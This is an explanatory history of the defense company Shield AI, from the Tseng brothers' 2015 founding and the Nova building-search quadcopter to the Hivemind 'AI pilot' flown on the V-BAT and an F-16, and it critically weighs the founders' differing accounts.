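# Ryan Tseng on why Shield AI was founded and what its mission is

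## How Ryan Tseng says he came to co-found Shield AI, 2015 to 2017

Shield AI is an American defense company in San Diego that makes military drones and autonomy software, which lets a vehicle sense its surroundings, decide and move with nobody steering. Ryan Tseng, his brother Brandon and the engineer Andrew Reiter founded it in 2015. Its mission, according to a press release (Shield AI, 2025), is "protecting service members and civilians with intelligent, autonomous systems". The company began with Nova, a small quadcopter that searched buildings ahead of troops, and later developed what it calls an AI pilot for aircraft as large as fighter jets. The founders say both products serve the same mission. Whether their purpose changed along the way depends a good deal on how they describe the company's beginnings.

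Ryan was an entrepreneur before he entered defense. In Shield AI's *3 Pieces of Leadership Advice* (2018), an interview on the company's website, he recalled that he took a degree in electrical engineering because his father, an electrical engineer, would help pay for nothing else. Right after college he started WiPower, which developed wireless charging, and later sold it to the chipmaker Qualcomm. Fortune (2024) dates the sale to 2010. He also founded Kitchen Safe, which made a container with a time lock for people who want to keep themselves away from snacks or screens. He pitched it on the television show Shark Tank, according to *From Startup to Defense Tech Leader*, an account by Dorm Room Fund, one of Shield AI's first investors.

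Brandon went to the US Naval Academy and spent seven years in the Navy. He was assistant chief engineer on the USS Pearl Harbor before he became an officer in the SEALs, the Navy's special operations force. Reiter had worked for five years on perception and sensor fusion at Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company. Sensor fusion means combining the readings of several sensors into one picture of the surroundings. He was Shield AI's first chief technology officer and held the post until July 2018.

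Ryan was chief executive until 13 May 2025, when Gary Steele, who had run the software firm Splunk, replaced him. The company presented the change as Ryan's decision and named him president, a role in which he would work with senior policy and defense leaders in the United States and abroad. By December 2025 his title was chief strategy officer, according to the Fortune profile *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025).

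### The account Ryan gave in June 2025

Ryan gives his fullest account of the founding in *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), the transcript of a conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute. The conversation took place on 9 June 2025, ten years after the events and four weeks after Steele replaced him. His new job required him to win over the audience he was speaking to.

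Tseng said he had run Qualcomm's wireless-charging group for about four years when, for the first time in his career, he lost the "fire in the belly". He took time off to work out what would restore it for the rest of his life, and settled on three conditions: a noble mission, extraordinary people to work with, and a chance to "define the possible". He had already told part of this story in the 2018 interview, before the company's success. He said then that toward the end of his time at Qualcomm he decided he didn't want to be an entrepreneur for its own sake, but wanted to build an organization that worked at the cutting edge and did some good in the world.

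Then Brandon, who was applying to Harvard Business School, asked for help with his admission interview. The brothers are competitive, and Ryan found the request unusual. He started with a stock question about the hardest situation Brandon had faced. Ryan expected a lame answer because he had been to business school. Instead, Brandon told a story of service and sacrifice for teammates and for people who could not defend themselves, and it brought Ryan to tears.

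The business idea came several weeks later, when Ryan encouraged his brother Brandon to think about what he wanted to do in life. Brandon wanted to use the best self-driving car engineering to protect service members and civilians. Ryan thought it was an amazing mission but "a dumb business". He had sold a technology company and knew how investors thought, and he expected very few of them to even listen.

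Brandon persisted, and Ryan told him to talk to a hundred strangers and find out how real the problem was. Brandon agreed on the condition that Ryan came too, and Ryan, who had no job at the time, went along. Ryan did not say how many people they talked to or who those people were. He was struck by the size of the problem and "how little was being done about it".

Building clearance shocked Ryan most. Troops search a building room by room for threats, and someone has to go through each door first without knowing what is behind it. His brother Brandon had him put on the gear and go through it with him. Ryan said he was "blown away" that people do this, and he came to believe that the lack of "eyes and ears" in the right places was costing lives and that autonomy could help. He added that the gap might be just past a doorway or across a whole theater of war. That description fits the aircraft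 company of 2025 at least as well as the three-person effort of 2015.

Ryan had originally doubted that investors would pay for the idea. Evidence that soldiers needed it changed his mind, but didn't resolve his doubt about investors. Over the next two years, that doubt proved correct.

Ryan's 2018 account of why he joined is shorter and gives Reiter a larger part. In it, Ryan says he joined Brandon and Reiter to create the company because Brandon's example made him want to protect service members and civilians, and Reiter made him believe that "the necessary technologies were within reach". At CSIS, Reiter appears only later, as the engineer whom the brothers persuaded to quit his job. The 2018 answer doesn't mention the interview practice, the hundred strangers or the clearance exercise, but it was only three sentences long, so the omissions prove little. Still, these scenes rest on Ryan's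 own account, mostly from 2025. Dorm Room Fund also describes the interview practice, but in its version Brandon presents his thesis about artificial intelligence during the practice and the brothers agree that the problem is worth solving, with no mention of Ryan's doubts.

### What Brandon had seen in Afghanistan

At CSIS Ryan did not say what happened in the story that made him cry, but Brandon's own accounts and the reporting on him show the kind of experience that lay behind the company. According to the Times Free Press, Brandon looked back on Afghanistan, wondered why his team had no way to see inside the buildings it was about to raid, and took that question to Ryan. Wang, Yuan and Segal (2025), in *Shield AI*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, write that Brandon served two tours in Afghanistan and saw soldiers risk their lives, and sometimes lose them, because they entered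 compounds knowing almost nothing about what was around the next corner.

The columnist David Ignatius gave the most specific report, writing in The Washington Post in 2021 that Brandon's unit had suffered casualties in Uruzgan province after poor reconnaissance of a hostile building. This may have been the story Brandon told his brother, but neither brother makes the connection in the interviews where they describe the founding. Ryan's summary, which mentions people who could not stand up for themselves, could describe many kinds of mission.

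Brandon, too, sometimes starts the story somewhere other than the buildings. He told S&P Global that in 2015 he asked himself what the military of 2035 would look like, decided that AI should be piloting and commanding every military asset, and recruited Ryan and Reiter to that vision. In Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says that he first spent years reading about AI, then looked for problems to solve and kept returning to the ones he had faced himself. The consulting firm Booz Allen, in *Shield AI's Brandon Tseng Discusses AI-Powered Autonomy at Tactical Edge* (2025), introduces him as a former SEAL who drew on that experience to start a company for protecting service members and civilians.

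These accounts could all be true, since a SEAL who reads about self-driving cars may well have a large idea and a small first use for it, but they imply different purposes for the company. If the raid came first, Shield AI exists to keep soldiers from entering rooms without knowing what is inside, and anything larger is an extension of that. If the vision of 2035 came first, the quadcopter was only a starting point. Ryan's account falls between the two, because the idea he calls dumb is already a broad one about autonomy, but what won him over was the danger soldiers face at a doorway.

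### Thirty investors and a bus ride

Brandon gives the most exact count of the refusals in *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft* (Tseng, 2026). He says the founders met 30 investors in Silicon Valley in August 2015 and all of them said no, then met 25 more the next year and two said yes. Dorm Room Fund also reports 30 meetings but only 29 refusals. The thirtieth investor offered $5 million on a condition the founders would not accept, which is presumably why Brandon counts it as a no.

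Accounts of the investor's condition differ in detail. Ryan says the investor wanted the company to change its mission, and Wang and colleagues write that it had to abandon its mission. Mathews writes that it had to give up its military focus and go commercial. Only Dorm Room Fund names a product, saying that Shield AI was to make drones that take selfies. That fits the other accounts, since a selfie drone is a commercial product, and the fund could easily have heard this detail because it was examining the company in those months. Still, it is the only source for the detail, and none of the accounts names the investor.

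Ryan had assured Reiter, whom he calls a rising star in the field, that the company would raise the money and all would be fine. But after trying every contact he had, he brought back only one offer, and it left out the mission. Ryan remembers Reiter saying he would "rather go out of business trying to make mission impact" than take the money. They turned the offer down. Dorm Room Fund quotes Reiter in exactly the same words, so the two accounts probably share a source, and Dorm Room Fund's does little to corroborate Ryan's.

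Ryan says it then took another year to get a term sheet, which sets out an investor's proposed terms. In the meantime, the company had about $100,000 from friends and family and an investment from Dorm Room Fund. The fund's internal notes recorded concerns about the 20-minute battery life and general skepticism toward defense technology. Its committee weighed these against the founders' mix of technical, military and business experience and a technology license from Draper.

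By 2016 time was running out. Ryan took an eight-hour bus from San Diego to Oakland to see the investor David Frankel, and kept making his case into dinner. Wang and colleagues link that meeting to the company's first term sheet, for $800,000, a figure Ryan also gives. They say Frankel, Shivon Zilis and Satya Patel led the seed round, a startup's first substantial funding.

The founders had thus accepted less than a sixth of the sum they had refused. That choice is the strongest evidence of their purpose in the founding story. People who wanted to build drones and had picked the military as a likely customer would have had every reason to take the $5 million. The refusal makes it hard to argue that the mission was added later, although it doesn't show which machines the founders thought the mission required.

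Their first customer was the Defense Innovation Unit, an office the Pentagon set up in 2015 to work with startups. It was so new that its website listed no location. Brandon worked out from a reflection in a photograph that it was at Moffett Field, in Silicon Valley. He took an Uber there and tried to walk in through the front door, but the staff sent him home. The unit awarded the company a contract in 2016, and the company began work on quadcopters for special operations forces.

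Ryan says the next milestone came in 2017, when the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the Series A, the first large round after the seed money. Dorm Room Fund says the firm had hesitated earlier. Both brothers like to repeat what Peter Levine, the partner responsible, said about the investment. In Ryan's version, Levine said he sometimes looks for the investments that seem dumbest, because they turn out either crazy or brilliant. In Brandon's, Levine told a class at Harvard Business School that he had just put money into his dumbest idea yet, and when Brandon phoned him about it, Levine compared Shield AI to Uber and Airbnb. Levine told Mathews that it was "really, really uncommon, if non-existent" for venture firms to back companies that sold to the Defense Department first.

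Wang and colleagues write that Brandon founded the company in 2015 after receiving his Harvard degree, but Ryan says the idea emerged before Brandon started there. Ryan's order of events looks right, and Brandon's anecdote supports it. If Levine had already invested when he gave that lecture, and Brandon was at the school at the time, then Brandon was a student well after the founding. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Ryan at CSIS and had studied at Harvard himself, also remembers Shield AI as one of the startups in the university's innovation lab, where Brandon claimed a desk by putting his own name tag on it.

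### Project Maven and the mood of 2015

Ryan is less reliable on why the investors refused. When Allen asked why a defense startup had looked like such a bad idea in 2015, Ryan said, in part, that investors dismissed the obvious successes, Palantir and SpaceX, because billionaires had started them. He also recalled "the Maven thing going on at Google", a letter, and people who openly opposed supporting national security.

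The Pentagon launched Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyze drone video, in April 2017. In the spring of 2018, Google employees circulated their letter against the company's part in it. By then Shield AI had turned down the $5 million, raised its seed round, won its first contract and signed up Andreessen Horowitz. The protest cannot have deterred anyone who met the founders in August 2015. Mathews gets the order right, placing the founding "not long before" the protests at Google.

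This was probably a slip of memory. Ryan hedged the remark with "I think", and elsewhere in the same conversation he dated the purchase of the drone maker Martin UAV to 2020, a year too early. But the slip changes the explanation, because including Maven implies that the founders were defying Silicon Valley's opposition to military work. Brandon, however, told Masters of Scale that defense technology did not exist as a category in 2015, and that people "couldn't even shun it because no one was talking about it".

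Brandon's version fits the dates better and matches what the investors themselves have said. Dorm Room Fund's notes list concerns about batteries and a doubtful market, and Levine talks of rarity. Some investors probably also found defense work distasteful. Wang and colleagues write that investors admired the team but would not invest in anything to do with defense, and Mathews says military work was "exceedingly controversial" among Silicon Valley technologists then. But they were all writing in 2025, after the Google revolt had become part of how people remember the decade.

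Ryan's comment from nearer the time is more measured than any of these. On 12 June 2018, the month Google told its staff it would not renew the Maven contract, Shield AI published the interview in which he was asked about the challenges of building a startup for the defense sector. He answered that he did not believe the market made life "uniquely hard or easy" for a startup, and that a successful company understands its market and works out how to succeed in it. Seven years later he told CSIS that the mission had made the company's start "very difficult", and that a startup can hardly prepare for how many people in the government's buying system have a vote.

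The two statements differ partly because the questions did. In 2018 he was talking about a market, meaning customers, while most of the hardship in the later story comes from investors. He was also speaking as chief executive on his own company's website, where recruits and customers would read him, and he had no reason to advertise how close the company had come to failing. By 2025 the near failure counted in the company's favor. The refusals are well attested, since an early investor describes them too. His remarks about government buying are harder to reconcile with what he said in 2018, and he seems either to have changed his mind or to have been guarded the first time.

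Two weeks after the first interview, Shield AI published it again as *Meet Our Leaders* (2018), without the question about the defense market. The editors also cut the questions about his hobbies and about other technologies he found exciting, so they may only have wanted a shorter interview. They added one sentence to his answer about why he had joined, a prediction that Shield AI would become a leader in national security through its technology, its execution and its "unique insight into the nation's intelligence requirements".

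## The Nova quadcopter and the mission as first explained, 2018 to 2020

Shield AI built Nova to enter a room before the first soldier, who cannot tell whether a family or a gunman is inside. According to the Times Free Press, Brandon ran into this problem in training. He was practicing a raid on a building in Mississippi when a slug of paint hit him in the face and his instructor told him he was dead. *Shield AI — Autonomous Tactical Airborne Drone*, a catalogue entry from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the company's first customer, calls sending troops to clear rooms risky and says the practice often kills soldiers and "innocent civilians". Civilians are in danger partly because a soldier who expects an ambush has only an instant to judge whether the person in the room is a threat.

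Most ordinary drones are designed to look down from a safe altitude, and they cope poorly with tunnels, underground facilities and parking structures, according to DIU's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Indoors they lose GPS because the satellite signal is already very weak when it reaches the ground. Concrete also weakens the pilot's radio link. A remotely piloted drone that loses both has no position fix and receives no instructions, so Nova had to determine its own position and fly itself.

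Kelsey Atherton reported in *Check Out The Pentagon’s Likely New Autonomous Drone* that DIU's first contract with Shield AI paid $1 million for a nine-month prototype project on behalf of the Naval Special Warfare Command, which mostly oversees the SEALs. The company had already published a video of quadcopters exploring and mapping the inside of buildings. They looked to Atherton like commercial models with extra sensors. The operator pressed one button to launch them and another to call them back.

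### How Nova searches a building

No single sensor works everywhere. In *On The Challenges of Autonomy*, an interview that Shield AI (2019) published that January, Reiter explained that GPS fails indoors and cameras fail in the dark. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, fails in places with too little distinctive structure, such as a long bare corridor. Nova carries all three and about a dozen other sensors, and its software constantly adjusts how much weight it gives each one.

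Much of the engineering deals with ordinary obstacles. Dust confuses lidar, so the software finds and removes the pattern dust makes in the data. Glass and mirrors are hard to detect with light, so the engineers added acoustic sensors. In a narrow hallway, the rotors can stir up vortices that reduce lift, so the engineers kept the quadcopter as light as possible to limit them.

The software uses sensor readings to work out where the quadcopter is, how it is moving and which way it is facing, a process engineers call state estimation. Peter Lommel, then the company's head of autonomy, gave a worked example in *On State Estimation*, which Shield AI (2019) published that February. In his example, the robot is 10 meters east and 5 meters north of its starting point, facing north, and detects an object 2 meters ahead. The software marks the object on its map at 10 east, 7 north. To reach a destination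 at 10 east, 10 north, the robot has to fly north and go around the object. But if the robot is actually at 15 north, flying north takes it away from the destination, and the object is in the wrong place on its map. Once the software has a path, a controller converts the direction and speed into a separate speed for each of the four motors.

*On Mapping* (Shield AI, 2019) describes one kind of map the company uses, the occupancy grid. The software divides the space into squares, or into cubes for a three-dimensional map, and estimates how likely each one is to contain an obstacle. Every new reading changes the estimates, so one bad reading need not ruin the map. Errors in position are more troublesome because each position estimate builds on the one before, and small errors add up to a large one, which engineers call drift. To correct it, the software keeps a history of where the robot has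 been and adjusts the map when the robot revisits an area. A small quadcopter can't carry much computing power, so the engineers rely on approximations.

Because Nova is supposed to search the whole interior, it picks its next destination from the parts of the map it has not yet visited. According to DIU, it can head for the unexplored spaces nearest the entrance and go through doors it earlier identified as closed, presumably after someone has opened them.

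Soldiers outside see the map and live 720p video, with a delay of less than 300 milliseconds. Reiter said that Nova annotates objects of interest on the video and searches a whole building in a few minutes. The operator directs the search without flying the drone. According to Shield AI's product page *Nova 2*, the operator of the later model selects a door or window that the software has highlighted, or draws a box around the area to search. The software marks any people it detects on the map, and a vibration alerts the operator. Live video needs a radio link. If the link drops, the drone keeps searching on its own, but the soldiers presumably learn nothing new until the drone reconnects or flies back out.

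Shield AI later gave a less favorable account of the first Nova. *Autonomy for the World*, a company case study from January 2025, describes it as having a single camera and a lidar that scanned in two dimensions, and as struggling in complex three-dimensional spaces. Reiter had said in 2019 that it flew up and over obstacles. Both accounts may well be true, but the case study was explaining why the engineers had started again, so the company had less reason to praise the old model.

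Nova 2 has 15 cameras, maps its surroundings at a resolution of 5 centimeters and uses infrared lights to fly in complete darkness. Its computer was ten times as capable as the old one but had 30 to 40 times as much data to process. Early prototypes updated their plans only once or twice every ten seconds, which was too slow for a real mission. After months of work, the engineers raised the rate to 20 times a second for nearby movements and twice a second for the overall route.

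They also had to change how the drone chose where to go. On a flat map, it could head for the boundary between explored and unexplored space, but that method didn't scale to three dimensions. Nova 2 instead ranks a sample of possible viewpoints by how much new information each should provide.

Long tunnels and reflections from glass still caused trouble. Nova 2 also sometimes ran into shower curtains because its propellers made them move, the Times Free Press reports. Shield AI had already acknowledged the general problem in a 2018 interview, *What is State Estimation in Robotics?*, which described "a really big difference between demonstrating a capability and making it work" every time. An unreliable drone can be worse than none in a building search, because if it misses a gunman, the soldiers may enter less carefully than they would have without it.

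### Where Nova went, and whether it saved lives

Special operations forces were the first to use Nova in combat. In a talk on 15 January 2026, reported in Aerospace America's *Defense Startup Debuted World’s First AI-Piloted Fighter Jet Requiring No Runway*, Ryan said this happened in 2018 and that the drone's job was to find bombs and barricaded shooters. Brandon says in Booz Allen's *Autonomy at the Tactical Edge* (2025) that the first deployment was in Afghanistan.

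Accounts of the quadcopter's use in Israel in October 2023 vary. Brandon told Struta (2024) that it was used to rescue hostages on 7 and 8 October. The Times Free Press, citing the company, reports that Israeli forces used it to search buildings that Hamas had attacked, looking for barricaded shooters and civilian victims. Mathews writes that they used it to explore Hamas's tunnels under Gaza that month. All three accounts could be true. The first two both come from the company and may describe the same operation. Mathews doesn't give a source for hers, so it may also come from the company.

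The claim that Nova saved lives also comes from the company. In January 2026 Ryan said it "has saved many lives in combat", quoting a customer he did not name. The founders' anniversary letter, *Ten Years of Shield AI* (Shield AI, 2025), says customers have told them "You saved our lives", but doesn't say which product the customers meant. Neither source describes an incident that an outsider could check. DIU's contract and catalogue entry are independent evidence that the military wanted such a drone and that Shield AI built one, but they don't show what happened on missions.

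Secrecy explains part of the gap. Brandon told Struta that special operations forces had used Nova on missions requiring presidential approval, and nobody publishes detailed reports on those. It is also hard to prove that a drone saved a life, because that depends on what would have happened without it. If Nova found an armed man behind a door and the soldiers stayed out, it very probably did save someone. I would expect that to have happened at least once in years of use, but there is no public basis for "many". <br>

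The founders' letter of June 2025 listed Nova among the products "delivering real-world impact", but by December Mathews was calling it "now-discontinued". The company may have dropped Nova in between, or the letter may have meant drones that customers already owned. Ryan told Mathews that the Defense Department's budget for quadcopters was relatively small, which gave the company a commercial reason to discontinue it even if the drone worked well.

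### Trust, and a funding round lost

Ryan understood early on that soldiers might not use Nova. In *The Role of Trust at Shield AI*, an interview Shield AI (2018) published in November, he called trust the product's most important aspect. He said that whether people choose to use Nova depends entirely on whether they trust it, and that without trust customers would not choose it "when people's lives are on the line".

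Most of that interview is about trust between people. Ryan said the founders spent eight hours of their first day discussing the company's mission and values, and that trust was the first value on their list. He wanted trust to affect hiring, performance reviews and dealings with investors. He hoped that if customers heard a recording of every conversation at the company, they would be proud to work with it.

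Tseng spoke of trust in colleagues and trust in a drone as if they were much the same. Honest people can still build a drone that flies into shower curtains, but the two kinds of trust are connected because soldiers can't inspect the software themselves and depend on the company to tell them where it fails.

Ryan's own honesty was tested a few days before a key funding round was due to close. According to Aerospace America's report of his January 2026 talk, he realized then that the company could not meet the financial projections he had made, and he called the final investor to say so. The investor admired his candor but withheld the money. Ryan remembered wanting to "puke my brains out", because it was "four years of crushing effort" and so many people and customers had put their faith in the company.

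He gave no date, but four years after the founding would be 2019. The company closed its Series B, its second large funding round, in early August of that year, so the investor may have pulled out of that round shortly before it closed. Losing the money would have hurt the company, which had revenue of $23 million in 2019 and lost about $100 million from 2019 to 2021, according to internal documents cited by the Times Free Press.

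Ryan is the only source for the story, and he told it to illustrate a lesson about values. Keeping quiet would also have been risky for him, since an investor who later learned he had known the projections were wrong could have accused him of deception. Still, he lost the investment by making the call, and making it fits what he had said about trust and investors in 2018.

### What Ryan meant by protection

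In June 2018 Ryan told Shield AI's interviewer that he wanted to help protect "service members and innocent civilians". He added first responders in *Seven Questions I Ask in Every Interview*, a later post on Shield AI's website. First responders made sense as customers for a drone that finds barricaded shooters, since police face such shooters too.

In Shield AI's *On Reaching New Milestones* (2019), which he wrote in August to announce the Series B, Tseng said the founders had wanted AI to keep troops and bystanders safe by offering "the best visibility and intelligence" where people had long been unable to look, "inside buildings and underground". With that information, soldiers can stay out of a room, find another way in, or hold their fire if a family is inside.

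The same information can also help them attack. DIU lists targeting first among the tasks for which Nova supplies missing information, ahead of building clearance. Ryan doesn't mention targeting in the 2019 post, though a soldier who knows which room a gunman is in can avoid him or kill him. Nova 2 can detect a person and mark the spot, but someone still has to judge whether that person is a gunman or a hostage.

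In the 2019 post, Ryan also hinted at a purpose larger than building searches, writing that the founders had believed from the outset that Shield AI could make a difference in "ground maneuver and well beyond". He was describing 2015 four years later, but the company had not yet bought any aircraft maker, so he wasn't adjusting the story to fit those purchases. The phrase is vague, however, and he didn't mention larger aircraft or preventing wars in the post. He also didn't call Nova's software an AI pilot there, as he did in 2026.

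By April 2020 Ryan was emphasizing scale more. In Shield AI's *On Hard Work & Grit* (2020), he wrote that the founders had set out to protect service members and civilians with artificially intelligent systems "at great scale", and that the company was "a long way from living up to our mission". The admission may be ordinary modesty in an essay about hard work. But special operations forces had been using Nova since 2018, and he evidently did not think a drone for searching buildings was enough to fulfill the mission.

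## From a quadcopter to an "AI pilot", 2020 to 2023

In April 2020, Ryan wrote that Shield AI was far from living up to its mission. At the time, its only product in the field searched buildings. By the end of 2023, its software had flown a modified F-16 against a human pilot, and the company was calling that software an AI pilot.

Shield AI uses "AI pilot" to mean software that flies an aircraft through a mission without GPS, communications or a remote pilot. Brandon told Booz Allen that the easiest way to think about it is as self-driving technology. A traditional autopilot follows a preplanned route. ASDNews (2026) reports that Hivemind, the company's autonomy software, can change the route on its own, for example to get around a no-fly zone.

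### When the company began to say "AI pilot"

The founders described their software differently at first. In April 2017 they were building a drone that finds people and threats in buildings "without a remote pilot", according to sUAS News' *Shield AI Raises $10.5 Million In Series A Funding* (2017). In October 2020, when Shield AI (2020) announced that it would work with the manufacturer Textron Systems on air, land and sea vehicles, it used the phrase "AI for maneuver", as did Ryan. In February 2021 the term was "self-driving software" in HRNxt's *Shield AI Raises $90 Million in Series C Funding* (2021).

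The earliest known use of "AI pilot" by either Shield AI or Ryan is in the company's announcement on 22 July 2021 that it had bought Heron Systems, a software company whose program had beaten a human F-16 pilot in simulation (Shield AI, 2021). Ryan said in the announcement that Heron had developed "the most advanced AI-pilot for fighter aircraft in the United States". Heron's general manager, Brett Darcey, also applied the term to Shield AI's existing software, saying it was the only operational AI pilot that could work without GPS or communications.

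So the company seems to have started using the name "AI pilot" with its fighter-jet software, and the founders then applied it to the earlier quadcopter. When Ryan said in January 2026 that an AI pilot had flown Nova in combat in 2018, he was using a name the company probably adopted about three years after those flights. The description may be fair, since Nova did fly itself, but it makes the early company sound more like the later one than it sounded at the time.

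By August 2023, Shield AI was introducing itself as the company "building the world's best AI pilot" (Shield AI, 2023). By March 2025, it had replaced that phrase in its standard introduction with "autonomy software and defense aircraft" (Shield AI, 2025). The brothers still use the earlier phrase when they speak.

### What Hivemind does on an aircraft

Brandon explained the software in *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*, a sponsored 2024 interview in The War Zone. He used a scheme from Nathan Michael, a robotics researcher from Carnegie Mellon University who replaced Reiter as chief technology officer in 2018. Michael divides every autonomous system into perception, cognition and action.

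Perception covers position estimates and mapping, which Nova also relied on, and recognizing objects such as a door, a missile launcher or a friendly aircraft. Cognition means deciding what to do given the mission, which may be to search every room in a building or, in the air, to find a radar or win a dogfight. Action means turning the decision into movement. Hivemind can leave part of this to the aircraft's existing autopilot. Shield AI's *World's Best AI Pilot* explains that Hivemind tells the autopilot where to go and the autopilot handles the controls. All the computing happens on board, because an aircraft that needed a distant server would be helpless once an enemy jammed the link.

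In the summer of 2023, three V-BATs, reconnaissance drones that take off and land on their tails, worked as a team to monitor simulated wildfires in a demonstration for the US Air Force. Shield AI expected to need up to another year before such teams could work without GPS and communications. That is much harder because the drones then have to coordinate by observing one another.

Reinforcement learning handles only part of an AI pilot's work. When Shield AI (2021) announced its Series D funding that August, it said it used other algorithms for planning, mapping and estimating position, and reinforcement learning only for finding and carrying out "winning tactics and strategies".

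The software learns by trial and reward. It flies a simulated fight, starting with poor or random maneuvers, and receives a numerical score. It might gain points for getting behind the opponent and lose them for hitting the ground. It then adjusts itself to make the choices that led to high scores more likely, and repeats this many times. This suits dogfighting because nobody can write a rule for every position two turning jets might get into, but it is easy to score who won. Heron trained several such programs together, so they could face opponents that were also learning. The weakness is that the software also learns any mistakes in the simulator's physics, and only flight in a real aircraft shows how much they matter.

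The War Zone asked Brandon whether a person monitors the aircraft when weapons are involved. He said "absolutely" and described an engineer who supervised a team of V-BATs while briefing about 20 government customers. But those V-BATs were on a demonstration flight, and the article doesn't specify who would approve a shot.

### Ryan's argument from the building to the battlefield

Ryan told CSIS that the founders began with buildings partly because they knew that mission and partly because "nobody would give us the keys to a jet". He thought that was probably wise, since they were three people in a garage. Their strategy of "climbing the aviation food chain" was to build an "AI backbone", prove it on quadcopters and then move it to larger and more important aircraft.

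Electronic warfare (EW), in which an enemy jams or deceives radios and satellite navigation, can cut off an aircraft outdoors much as walls cut off Nova. The argument depends on this similarity, and Ryan called the inside of a building or cave "a small version of an EW battlefield".

This is right about the lost signals, and it explains why a company that made indoor drones had something to offer aviators. But the indoor methods need nearby surfaces, such as the walls Nova measures with its lidar, and an aircraft over the sea has none. Ryan said that an aircraft can compare a camera's view of the ground with a map, but this fails in clouds, in darkness and over open water, and by his count it works in only one of "eight big conditions". Engineers therefore add other sensors, including star cameras and magnetometers.

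The position problem is worse over long distances. Nova can correct its drift by revisiting rooms it has already mapped, but the V-BAT, which could fly for 11 hours in 2021, may never pass the same place twice on a long outward leg.

Speed is another difficulty. Nova 2 updated its plan for nearby movements 20 times a second. A jet flying at 250 meters a second covers 12.5 meters between two such updates, and it can't stop and hover while the software plans its next move.

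Safety rules also change with the size of the aircraft. Crashing a small quadcopter is a minor problem, but a V-BAT costs about $1 million and an F-16 may have someone in it. Ryan said that in some American programs a change to flight software can take "the better part of a year". He counted airworthiness and protection against hacking among the things an autonomy company must get right. Flying a quadcopter successfully inside a building is little evidence of either.

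How much carried over in practice is hard to measure. Brandon told The War Zone that "90% of what we do" is shared from aircraft to aircraft, but didn't say whether he meant code, working hours or something else. He also said that the F-16 took three years and the Firejet, a small uncrewed jet made by Kratos, only 120 days. The difference is better evidence that the software had become easier to move, although the Firejet had nobody aboard to endanger. The three years probably include Heron's work before Shield AI bought it, because the purchase came only 17 months before the F-16 flew.

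However, the first V-BATs that Shield AI sent to Ukraine, early in the full-scale war, failed because they were not ready for jamming, as Ryan told CSIS. By then, the company had been operating drones indoors without GPS for about four years. It knew how to approach the problem, but it still had to solve it again on the larger aircraft.

### The F-18 pilot

Brandon told Booz Allen that he was talking to people about putting self-driving technology on a quadcopter when a Naval Academy classmate who flew F-18s told him that aviators faced the same problem. In Syria, jamming was beginning to cut off GPS and communications and was grounding Predators and Reapers, the large remotely piloted drones that American forces relied on.

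He also said that modern air defenses had made some areas so deadly that commanders would not send pilots there, and he compared a pilot's odds of survival to those of someone who steps on a homemade bomb. Brandon calls this his "aha" moment, when he realized that the autonomy "we were developing for small quadcopters" could solve a life-or-death problem for advanced aircraft.

Brandon doesn't date the conversation. The early pitching suggests 2015 or soon after, but the words "we were developing" suggest that work had already started. The detail about Syria also suggests a date after the founding in July 2015, since Russia, the most likely source of serious jamming there, sent in its forces that September. Brandon may have mixed what his friend said with things he learned later. If the conversation took place roughly when he implies, the idea of larger aircraft came early, though after that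 of the quadcopter.

### AlphaDogfight, two purchases and an F-16

Heron worked on fighter jets, in simulation, before Shield AI did. In August 2020 it won the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in which programs flew simulated F-16s against one another at close range. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory also took part in the project, and the semifinalists included Lockheed Martin and Aurora Flight Sciences, according to Janes. Heron's program then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

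Cushman, in *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward*, cites DARPA for a count of seven rival companies, while Shield AI mentioned five other AI pilots when it announced the purchase. Heron won AlphaDogfight 11 months before Shield AI bought it. Brandon obscured this in 2024 when he said that Shield AI had succeeded with the F-16 partly because "we" had won the contest.

Gregory Allen, Ryan's interviewer at CSIS, was working at the Defense Department in 2020 and remembers the result as a wake-up call for generals and fighter pilots. It seems to have been an opportunity for Shield AI too. Brandon says the company had already discussed in 2019 whether to build or buy software for fighter jets, and when it talked to Heron, it found "very little overlap" in what the two had built. That was a good reason to buy Heron, but it also means the software Shield AI had proved in buildings did not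 include the skill that made Heron valuable.

Six days after the Heron announcement, Shield AI (2021) said it had agreed to buy Martin UAV, which made the V-BAT. It described the purchase as part of a "deliberate strategy" to put Hivemind on many kinds of uncrewed aircraft. But Brandon says that when he and Ryan had talked about climbing the food chain, he had "always assumed we'd do it organically". He calls buying both companies at once the boldest bet Shield AI ever made. The brothers had to persuade the board, and he says they raised $225 million and closed both deals within three months. The amount matches the company's August funding announcement, which reported $210 million in equity and expected $15 million more.

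Ryan dates the purchases to 2020, which is when Heron won but not when either company was sold. A similar slip appears in Aerospace America's report of his January 2026 talk, which says Shield AI "operationalized" the V-BAT in 2020. The aircraft belonged to Martin UAV then, and the US Marine Corps and others were already using it at sea. Martin UAV won a Navy competition with it in April 2021, before Shield AI bought the company.

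The F-16 flights were a joint effort within a DARPA program called Air Combat Evolution. They used the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that software could control it. An AI pilot first flew the real aircraft in December 2022. Brandon says that a pilot on board pushed a button, took his hands off the controls and let Hivemind maneuver the aircraft. In 2023 the X-62A flew a dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. Ryan describes both flights as objectives that the company set and met. Neither brother says who won the dogfight. Brandon claims that Shield AI's fighter pilot software wins 99.9% of its engagements, but he doesn't say against whom or whether he means simulations.

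According to Aerospace America, Shield AI in 2023 "became the first company to fly a combat aircraft with an AI pilot". The year is wrong, because Ryan had told CSIS that an AI pilot flew the F-16 in 2022. "First" is also doubtful if it implies that Shield AI did this alone, since Brandon told The War Zone that "some other providers flew as well" with their own software. He added that Shield AI was chosen to go first and was later the only company kept on. That may be true, but he said it in an interview the company had paid for.

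Shield AI was part of the team that first put AI against a human pilot in real jets. DARPA organized the program and the Air Force provided the aircraft. When the work became a finalist for the Collier Trophy, an American aerospace award, Ryan described the finalist as "the program, including Shield AI". The law firm Pillsbury, which advised the company on its funding, repeats a narrower claim from a company press release, that Shield AI had more hours of autonomous fighter maneuvers than any other company. That is plausible for a company that kept flying after its rivals had stopped.

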